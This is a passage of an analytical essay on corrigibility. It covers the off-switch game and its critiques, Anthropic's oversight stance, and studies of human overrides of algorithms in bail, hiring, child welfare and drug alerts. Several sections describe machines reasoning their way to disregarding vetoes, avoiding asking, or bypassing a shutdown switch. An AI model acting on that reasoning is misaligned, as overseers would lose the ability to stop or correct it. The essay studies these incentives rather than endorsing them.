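
### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that aims to benefit a human but is unsure what would benefit her. The machine can act at once, which is worth $U$ to her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off. She knows $U$, which may be negative, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

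If the human judges correctly, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and vetoes it when $U$ is negative. Proposing therefore yields $U$ in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is $\max(U, 0)$. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so the same must hold for the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of proposing, and the right side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever is better. Proposing is strictly better whenever $U$ could be either positive or negative. Even a machine that assigns a 99% probability to its plan being beneficial gains by asking, provided that asking has no downside of its own, because this human will stop it only when the plan would do harm.

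Suppose that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Proposing to a perfect judge is worth 7, because she blocks every harmful action. Now let her err at a rate $e$, approving that share of harmful actions and blocking the same share of good ones. Proposing is then worth

$$7(1-e) - 6e = 7 - 13e$$

This beats acting as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so even a judge slightly better than a coin toss is worth consulting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reformulates the game similarly, with a two-outcome belief and a human who is rational with a fixed probability.

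The table shows what happens with an error rate of 0.2, first for this machine and then for one that starts out much more confident.

| | Prior chance of harm 30% | Prior chance of harm 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting | 1 | 8.5 |
| Value of proposing to a perfect judge | 7 | 9.5 |
| Value of proposing to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Chance of harm after her veto | 63% | 17% |
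| Expected $U$ after her veto | −8.9 | +4.8 |

By its own estimate, the first machine should stop when she vetoes. The second would still expect the action to do good, and would disregard her if it relied on that estimate. With these payoffs, an action is worth taking when the chance of harm is below one third. Her veto multiplies the odds of harm by four, so it can change the decision only if the machine's initial estimate of the chance of harm was above one ninth, or about 11%.

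The confident machine would not have asked in the first place if it had a choice. The gain from acting without asking is

$$E[U] - V(\text{propose}) = P(\text{veto}) \times E[U \mid \text{veto}]$$

For the second machine, this is 0.23 × 4.8, or 1.1, which is the gap between 8.5 and 7.4 in the table. Whenever a machine's objective favors disregarding a veto, it also favors not asking the doctor. Hospitals usually require their software to ask, so the conflict appears only after the doctor has said no.

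### How uncertain the machine has to be

People tend to make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the human approve an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give the exact condition for a machine whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Waiting for approval is at least as good as the alternatives when

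$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 5$, the human wrongly approves about 12% of actions worth −10 and 2% of those worth −20. A machine with $\sigma = 10$ should wait for her decision as long as the action's expected value is no more than 10. If learning halves $\sigma$, that limit falls to 2.5.

A system that obeys vetoes only because it is uncertain tends to become less obedient as it learns from them. A machine that is certain of $U$ has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that some uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human's rationality is limited.

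Designers can't fix this by making the machine more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the machine is most useful to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

The argument also requires vetoes to depend on $U$. If the human switched the machine off at random, the machine would gain nothing by waiting for her. When a doctor rejects a recommendation because she is too busy to act on it, her veto doesn't depend on $U$ either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the more extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

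### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looks at the same trade-off over many rounds. In each round, a human orders a robot to take an action. The robot estimates what she values from her orders so far, then follows the order or does something else. Its obedience is the probability that it follows the order, and its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it can expect compared with always following orders.

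"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that blind obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. With a fallible human, a robot that has a correct model of her and uses it optimally does at least as well as an obedient robot in every round, but it has to disobey sometimes to do better. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot's advantage grew and its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the human was more erratic, the robot's final advantage was larger but grew more slowly, because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

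All of this assumes that the robot's model includes the features of an action that the human might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some features from the model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience.

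A missing feature makes the robot disobey because the robot never follows an order that none of the preferences in its model can explain. For example, software might score drugs only on hospitalizations and side effects, and a doctor might veto one because the patient can't afford it. If the drug is better on both counts, no weighting of the two explains her veto, so the software would treat it as a mistake, even though it conveys private information that the software needs.

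Milli and colleagues propose a check for this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it works out whether preferences fitted to that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often would not have, the robot's model is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

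### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a veto is most needed when something in the machine is broken, and that the argument for deference assumes nothing is. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a human's goals by interacting with her.)

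In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, the formula that scores outcomes, that makes it score the −50 as +54. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it scores both possible outcomes, +2 and +54, above the safe action's 1. The −50 outcome therefore happens in one game in 20, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human has no strategy that makes the expected result positive.

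Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. It is uncertain about her preferences, as the theory requires, but not about the sign. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the command, she can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that starts to take the risky one. That yields 1 from working machines and 0 from faulty ones, or 0.9 on average.

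Even hard-coding compliance fails if the machine can avoid reaching the point where a person could stop it. A large reward for shutting down leads machines that are working properly to shut down too. A reward that exactly compensates for shutdown makes the machine indifferent to being stopped at that point, so it will bypass the switch for any small gain. Carey argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

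He also shows how the check that Milli and colleagues proposed can fail. Suppose the machine's model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human chooses the good one every time, so the machine's predictions of her all appear correct, and it then carries out the bad one. The AI Clinician's dose groups could hide a disagreement in a similar way, because the software records a match when the doctor's dose and the model's dose differ but fall into the same group.

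*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether this behavior is a feature, as Milli and colleagues see it, or a bug, as Carey does. Both can be right, since Milli and colleagues show its benefits when the robot's model is sound, and Carey shows the harm it does when the model is faulty. But the robot can't always tell whether its model is sound.

Later critics also question the premises. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) argues that an AI agent might not value learning about people's preferences, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn their real ones. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes the machine is already trying to serve the human's interests, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a human override has only downsides for an agent that treats its goal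 as settled.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets both the human and the machine hold private information, which is closer to a doctor working with a model. It finds that a machine with the right goal, working with a perfectly rational human, should sometimes act without asking.

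Their main example is a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
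| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would on average lose 1, and agree on version 2.0, where it would on average gain 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, partly because the user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern. Legacy code gains 3 or loses 1, and with modern code the user blocks the crash and allows the +5, so the average payoff is 1.75.

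Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. Usually, neither the doctor nor the model knows everything relevant that the other knows, and then giving the human more information can make it best for the model to ask less often. In a second variant of the example, the user at first sees only whether her system is some version of 1 or version 2, and the assistant should always ask. Once she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, the assistant's best policy is to run one of its two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

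A deployed system might avoid the problem by explaining itself. If the assistant in the first example could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be 2, better than either policy above. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial explanations don't guarantee this, and in some games, allowing the machine one additional message makes it defer less.

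Garber and colleagues don't recommend building machines that act without asking the human. The payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about, so a policy that maximizes them can still be undesirable. In their model, asking also places no burden on the human, which experience with medical alerts gives reason to doubt. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

A veto is also harder to interpret when the system lacks information the human had. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that together ensure a value-learning agent shuts down when it should. They require that the agent have access to what the human observed and that the human never request an unnecessary shutdown. Clinical settings meet neither requirement, because the software lacks some of what clinicians observe and clinicians sometimes reject sound recommendations.

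### Obeying every veto or weighing each one

The disputed case is the machine that initially estimated a 5% chance of harm. After the veto, it calculates an expected loss of 4.8 from complying. If its model is sound, complying with every such veto makes the human worse off on average, and Milli and colleagues' proof is the basis for letting the machine weigh vetoes rather than always comply. But its 5% estimate may be wrong. If the true chance of harm had been 30%, disregarding the veto would cost about 9. A one-in-four chance, before the veto, that 30% was correct would have been just enough to make complying the better choice.

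A machine that weighs vetoes can allow for possible errors in its own model, but only those it can represent. Carey's faulty machine assigns no probability to a sign error, and software with no variable for a drug's cost assigns none to an error about that cost. The veto protects people from these errors only if the machine complies regardless of its own estimate.

Some recent designs remove that dependence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task, so no expected benefit from the task can outweigh it. It proves that a machine with these objectives accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. An error in programming or training could still give the machine different objectives, and the proof would then not apply. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when a system should seek human oversight,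 without having the system infer the human's goals.

Agrawal and colleagues give another reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. Two machines that would each wait for approval on their own may stop waiting when they work together. In their two-machine model, the machines reliably keep deferring when the effects of their actions add up, but can stop when the effects interact. Drugs often interact, so a hospital that tested two prescribing systems separately couldn't assume that they would defer when used together.

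The strongest objection to unconditional compliance is that some people's vetoes do harm, as a toddler's might in a self-driving car. A designer can answer much of this objection by deciding in advance who holds the veto, so the machine doesn't have to judge each one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes roughly this approach. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, says that this "does not mean blind obedience". It means not actively undermining "appropriately sanctioned humans" who, for example, tell the system to stop.

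Requiring a system to stop when told is less demanding than requiring it to follow every order, but stopping isn't always harmless. In the off-switch game, stopping has a value of zero, whereas a patient with sepsis can get worse while nobody acts. In a hospital, the doctor who vetoes a treatment is still responsible for choosing another, so complying is much safer than it would be for a machine working alone.

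For advisory software, the case for complying with every authorized veto seems stronger, partly because the system has a better option than disregarding one. Suppose the confident machine complies and requests a second opinion from an equally good judge who errs independently. By the machine's own estimate, this has an expected value of 5.9, compared with 4.8 for going ahead despite the first veto. If the second judge approves, the chance of harm returns to 5%. If she also refuses, it rises to 46% and the expected value of going ahead falls to about −3.7, so stopping is better even by the machine's own estimate.

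## Overrides checked against outcomes in courts, hiring and child welfare

Seeing what happened after a rejection is a more direct way to check it than getting a second opinion. If a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm recommended jailing, the court later learns whether he came back for trial and whether the police arrested him again.

If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether release would have gone well. Researchers call this selective labels, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. Banks have the same problem, since they never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* warns that this one-sided feedback may make decision-makers too harsh. A judge can hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not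 about a jailed one who would have caused no trouble.

### Bail decisions with half the outcomes missing

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around the problem in bail cases, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, prior convictions and pending charges to give each defendant two scores, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is at its maximum. Judges see both scores and can override the recommendation for any reason. They can also detain defendants indirectly by setting bail they can't pay.

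Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The table shows where data on misconduct are missing.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge's decision | Cases | Share with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 28,208 | 14% |
| Release | Detain (a rejection) | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release (a rejection) | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detain | 2,721 | Unknown |

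Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. More than half of those rejections have no outcome to check because the judge detained the defendant. The 29% misconduct rate among defendants released against a recommendation to detain is also hard to interpret. Most of these defendants behaved, and whether it was a mistake to release them depends on how much risk a court should accept. The rate also can't be applied to the high-risk defendants who stayed in jail, because the judges tended to release those with shorter records.

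Guessing whether jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released doesn't establish how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share ranges from zero, if all of those defendants would have, to 98%, if none would have.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override the algorithm because she ranks defendants differently, or only because she wants to jail more or fewer people than its designers did. The radiologist who diagnosed pneumonia at a probability of 20% differed from her model in the second way. To separate the two motives, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants:

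$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

$M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released. $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate that would have resulted if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and follows the algorithm's ranking, she releases the same 80 people the algorithm would, so $\Delta_j$ is zero. This holds however strict she is. A positive $\Delta_j$ means she ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did.

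The court's records contain $M_j$ but not $M_{s(j)}$, because the 80 people the algorithm would release include some whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing value using the way the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so a person arrested at a given time and place is assigned a judge almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants on average, after adjusting for shift and date.

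Some of these judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a given cut-off. The misconduct rate among the people they release must then be close to the true rate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line reaches 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% whom the algorithm would release. They repeat this at nine cut-offs and join the results to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate the judges chose.

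For instance, at a release rate of about 80%, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 13.0%. A judge who released the same share and saw misconduct in 16% of cases would do three percentage points worse.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. They report the 90% and 10% figures again in the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

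It is surprising that experienced judges could do worse than random release. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the jailed defendants were less risky on average than those released. The two figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. This is a rough number, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would shift it by about six points.

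Releasing every defendant would lower the rate of misconduct but raise the number of cases. Out of 100 defendants, the judges release 83, of whom about 13 commit misconduct. Releasing all 100 would lead to about 15 cases. For a court that wants less misconduct, it is more useful to compare the algorithm with the judges at the judges' existing release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at those rates would prevent about 300 offenses a year.

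Luck explains some of the variation between judges, especially among those with few cases. In the raw data, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and correcting for this noise raises the estimate to 90%. To test whether skill also matters, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points above it in their later cases.

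### Override rates don't identify the better judges

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank the judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues divide them into 19 high-skill and 43 low-skill judges. A judge counts as high-skill unless there is at least a 90% probability that she does worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group is therefore larger than the 10% of judges thought to outperform the algorithm, and probably includes some who don't.

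The two groups override the algorithm about equally often. Their release rates are nearly identical at every level of the risk score, and both release far fewer people at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain. They also override it for similar defendants. Among people with the same score, both groups are about two percentage points more likely to release someone facing a drug charge, and 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. None of the algorithm's inputs has a significantly different effect on the two groups' decisions.

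An override rate can't show whether an expert's rejections are informative, because it counts good and bad rejections together. The careful expert from the earlier calculations rejects 15% of the recommendations of a model that is right 90% of the time. Someone who rejected recommendations at random could have the same override rate, but their rejections would carry no information.

Two judges may each jail one of every two defendants with the same age, charge and record. The better judge is the one who more often jails the person who would have offended if released. A developer who sees only the algorithm's inputs and the judges' decisions can't tell which judge that is.

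The judges' skill had no significant relationship with their experience, sex, race or political party, or with whether they had a law degree or had worked as a prosecutor. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with eight characteristics tested on 62 judges, one such result could be due to chance.

### Hiring managers who override a test

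Among hiring managers, a high override rate does seem to be a warning sign. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Introducing the test led to hires who stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicant pools, those who overrode the test more often made worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they have information the test doesn't capture. Angelova and colleagues cite the result as a sign that discretion may make hiring less accurate.

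Selective labels affect this study too, because a firm never sees how an applicant it turned away would have performed. Comparing managers who had similar applicants reduces this problem, much as comparing judges who had similar defendants does.

The bail data lean the same way as the hiring data, with more frequent overriding linked to worse outcomes, although the two studies appear to conflict on this. When Angelova and colleagues compare judges by their exact misconduct rates rather than by group, an override rate 10 points higher goes with misconduct about 2 points higher, relative to the algorithm. The standard error is 1.2 points, so the relationship could be chance. Even if managers who override more do worse on average, a few may override often and well. To identify them, a firm would need to track how their hires turned out, and a cap on overrides would restrict them too.

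### What the better judges may have known

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the two groups of judges perform differently because they use the algorithm's inputs differently. For each group, they trained a model to predict whom the judges would release, using only those inputs. They then estimated the misconduct that would have followed if the judges had always acted as predicted. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges themselves did about 1.7 percentage points better than their model, while the low-skill judges did about 2.8 points worse than theirs.

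Angelova and colleagues take this as evidence of private information, which the high-skill judges use well but which adds noise to the low-skill judges' decisions. Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, from a written report that contains several facts the algorithm ignores. The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicts misconduct very well. They were also more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult and people whose file contained an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, although both of those facts predict misconduct.

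A survey that 28 of the judges completed provides similar evidence. They rated how much each of 19 factors mattered in deciding whether to require money bail. High-skill judges were more likely to give weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less likely to give weight to race. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the private information that skilled judges use, and a developer could do this with the first three factors.

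The evidence that these particular facts explain judges' skill is weaker than the evidence that skill varies. When Angelova and colleagues added the facts they had coded from the written reports to the model of the high-skill judges, the unexplained advantage fell only from 1.74 points to 1.67, so most of what those judges know isn't in the coded facts. Some of the advantage may also be luck, because the study used the same cases to select the high-skill judges and to measure their performance.

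Low-skill judges are also influenced by events unrelated to the defendant. Angelova and colleagues found that after low-skill judges heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The fall came mostly from jailing people the algorithm had recommended releasing, and it was much larger for non-white defendants than for white ones. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

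A system that learned from those rejections would learn the effects of recent news. Here a log could help because it records when each decision took place, so a developer could look for a burst of rejections after a shocking case and give them less weight. The timing of rejections would not reveal the high-skill judges' better use of private information.

### How far the results depend on the method

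The comparison's two main assumptions are that the straight line correctly estimates the missing outcomes and that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. Angelova and colleagues changed both and recalculated the shares.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve in place of the straight line | 98% | 92% |
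| No adjustment for shift and date | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent new arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| Defendants charged with a felony | 78% | 14% |

Most judges do worse than the algorithm in every version of the analysis. Whether most also do worse than chance depends on the version, since the estimated share ranges from 14% to 92%. The main estimate of 69% is itself imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

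Judges in this city are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes a good decision easier to define. They may still care about other things, and if some accepted more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally, the method would wrongly classify them as unskilled. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same risk. The method would be much harder to apply in settings with several legitimate goals, such as sentencing. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the researcher Ashesh Rambachan, who writes that replacing judges with algorithms has effects "that depend on the policy maker's objective".

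The method also makes the less secure assumption that a defendant's risk is the same whichever judge releases him. High-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision, whereas low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from predicting who was safe to release. In that case, the algorithm would need a better option to recommend than "release" or "detain", but its ranking of defendants wouldn't need correcting.

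The comparison shows that a typical judge's decisions, taken together, are worse than the algorithm's, but it doesn't show whether any single override was right. Some of that judge's overrides will have been right, but the overall result is a good reason not to train on all of them as corrections.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls the county should investigate. A tool shows them a risk score based on the county's records about the family. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers could later work out what the scores should have been, and therefore which ones had been wrong.

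The staff changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the terms used earlier, $s$ was higher than $f$, and their rejections were evidence of an error.

This design avoids selective labels because it doesn't require knowing what happened to the child. A corrected score exists for every call, including those that nobody investigated. But the design measures only whether staff caught departures from the score that a working tool would have shown, and that score can itself be wrong about a family. Staff could also read much of the information that the tool had garbled, so these errors may have been easier to spot than an ordinary misprediction.

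Hotline staff can therefore be good at rejecting faulty scores even though most bail judges are bad at overriding a working algorithm. An alert person can notice a broken input, but improving on an algorithm that is working normally requires information that isn't in its inputs. Most of the bail judges apparently didn't or couldn't use such information. A rejection is therefore better evidence of a software fault than of a working model misjudging a case. A developer who sees a sudden rise in rejections should probably check the inputs before retraining the model.

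### Testing whether experts know more than the inputs

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still know something useful. Alur and colleagues, in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), propose a statistical test for this. It asks whether the expert's judgement $\hat{Y}$ still helps to predict the outcome $Y$ once the model's inputs $X$ are fixed. The test starts from the assumption that it doesn't:

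$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The test pairs cases that have the same or nearly the same inputs, then swaps the expert's judgements within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, the swaps should not, on average, change how well the judgements fit the outcomes. If the real judgements fit the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert must have been using other information.

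Suppose a doctor sees 20 pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical records, but only one will get worse, and she predicts which. If she guessed, she would be right about 10 times. If she is right 16 times, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 0.6%, so she probably saw something in the patients that the records left out.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard screening score did not use, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. By the bail study's measure, total accuracy, such doctors would count as worse than the algorithm. The score's better accuracy gives a developer reason not to let every override stand, but the doctors' extra information is also a reason to find out what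 they saw and add it to the inputs.

If the test's paired cases differ slightly, the expert may simply be reacting to that difference. A negative result may mean only that there were too few close pairs. A positive result shows that the expert's judgements contain useful information, but not which rejections contain it.

Selective labels are another obstacle. The test needs the outcome for both cases in a pair, so a developer couldn't run it on two similar defendants if the judge had released one and jailed the other. In bail cases, the judge would have to state a prediction separately from the decision, and the developer would have to use only pairs in which both defendants were released.

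### Following a recommendation without agreeing with it

Outcomes are easier to find when a judge accepts a recommendation to release, but acceptance may not mean that the judge agreed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that fear of blame will lead judges to accept some advice they disagree with. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found behavior in Kentucky's bail system that fits this prediction.

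Kentucky's judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should not have affected their decisions, because it added no information about the defendant. If the recommendation also protected them from blame, they should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants.

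Albright compared the low- and moderate-risk cases with the high-risk cases, which received no new recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by 50%. The increase was about 40% in a second comparison, which used only cases near the line between moderate and high risk, where defendants are most alike.

Both figures overstate the effect of the recommendation alone, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some hadn't been doing. To estimate how often judges used it before the policy, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in judges' decisions at that line suggested that they had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in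 marginal cases. The recommendation also affected decisions about people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

If lenient decisions rose by 30% to 40%, as estimated, then roughly 23% to 29% of the lenient decisions that followed a recommendation would not have happened without it. In about a quarter of the marginal cases in which a judge accepted the recommendation, the same judge would have set money bail at the same risk level a month earlier. Counting every acceptance as support for the recommendation would therefore overstate how often judges independently agreed with it.

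A judge might plausibly follow a recommendation to avoid blame, but might also follow it because it shows what the state wants or because doing so is easiest. Any of these reasons would make acceptances weaker evidence. Promising not to punish overrides would help only if the reason is fear of blame.

Other courts may respond less strongly to risk assessment tools. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review also finds little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates drop by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain. But the score printed on the report changes at the same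 point, so the recommendation may not be the only cause of the drop.

Kentucky's judges also differed in how they responded to the recommendations. In a 2024 version of the study, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same risk score. This was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions. A developer who compared rejection rates by race might conclude that the algorithm underestimated the risk of Black defendants, when much of the difference came from which judge heard the case.

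## Rejected alerts, readings and treatment advice in medicine

Rejections are often easier to check in a hospital than in a court, because a second clinician can judge from the patient's chart whether the first one had a good reason. Most studies of this kind concern drug alerts. A doctor orders a drug, the software warns about an allergy, an interaction or the dose, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. These alerts mostly follow rules that people wrote, so an override is evidence about a rule rather than a learned model. The log looks the same whether the rule or the doctor was wrong.

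*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that chart reviewers judged appropriate varied even more, from 29.4% to 100%.

### Equal override rates, opposite verdicts

The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarizes a study by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate overall, but the rate varied very widely. The table shows some of the study's results, as the review reports them, alongside results from six intensive-care units at a Boston hospital.

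| Setting | What the alert warned about | Alerts overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Outpatients | Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Outpatients | Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Intensive care | Kidney function | 97% | 88% |
| Intensive care | Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2% | 14% |

Outpatient doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. Per 1,000 alerts of each type, they would have had good reason for about 710 allergy overrides and about 95 kidney overrides. A hospital that switched off the alerts its doctors overrode most often would treat the two types alike and lose a kidney warning that doctors were usually wrong to override.

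The formula from the earlier section on Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose an alert is right 25% of the time, and doctors reject 95% of the wrong warnings and 27% of the right ones. They override 78% of all warnings, and 91% of those overrides are correct. Suppose a different alert is right 90% of the time, and doctors reject 94% of the wrong warnings and 76% of the right ones. They again override 78%, but only 12% of the overrides are correct. The override rate depends on both the quality of the alert and the quality of the doctors' decisions, so a developer needs at least one other measurement to separate them.

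A low override rate is no more reassuring. The intensive-care doctors accepted nearly every warning about drugs unsuitable for older patients, yet the few overrides were mostly bad ones. (Reviewers approved 3 of 21, so the 14% is very rough.)

An earlier study at the same hospital, covering 2009 to 2011, found that doctors overrode 74% of kidney alerts in intensive care and that only 27% of the overrides were appropriate. The hospital had built that alert system itself and tailored the kidney rules to its patients. After it switched to a commercial system, both the override rate and the share of appropriate overrides rose. The new system also fired on routine orders for potassium and magnesium, which made up half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined. Doctors may not have become better at judging alerts, since the new system gave them many more that were appropriate to override.

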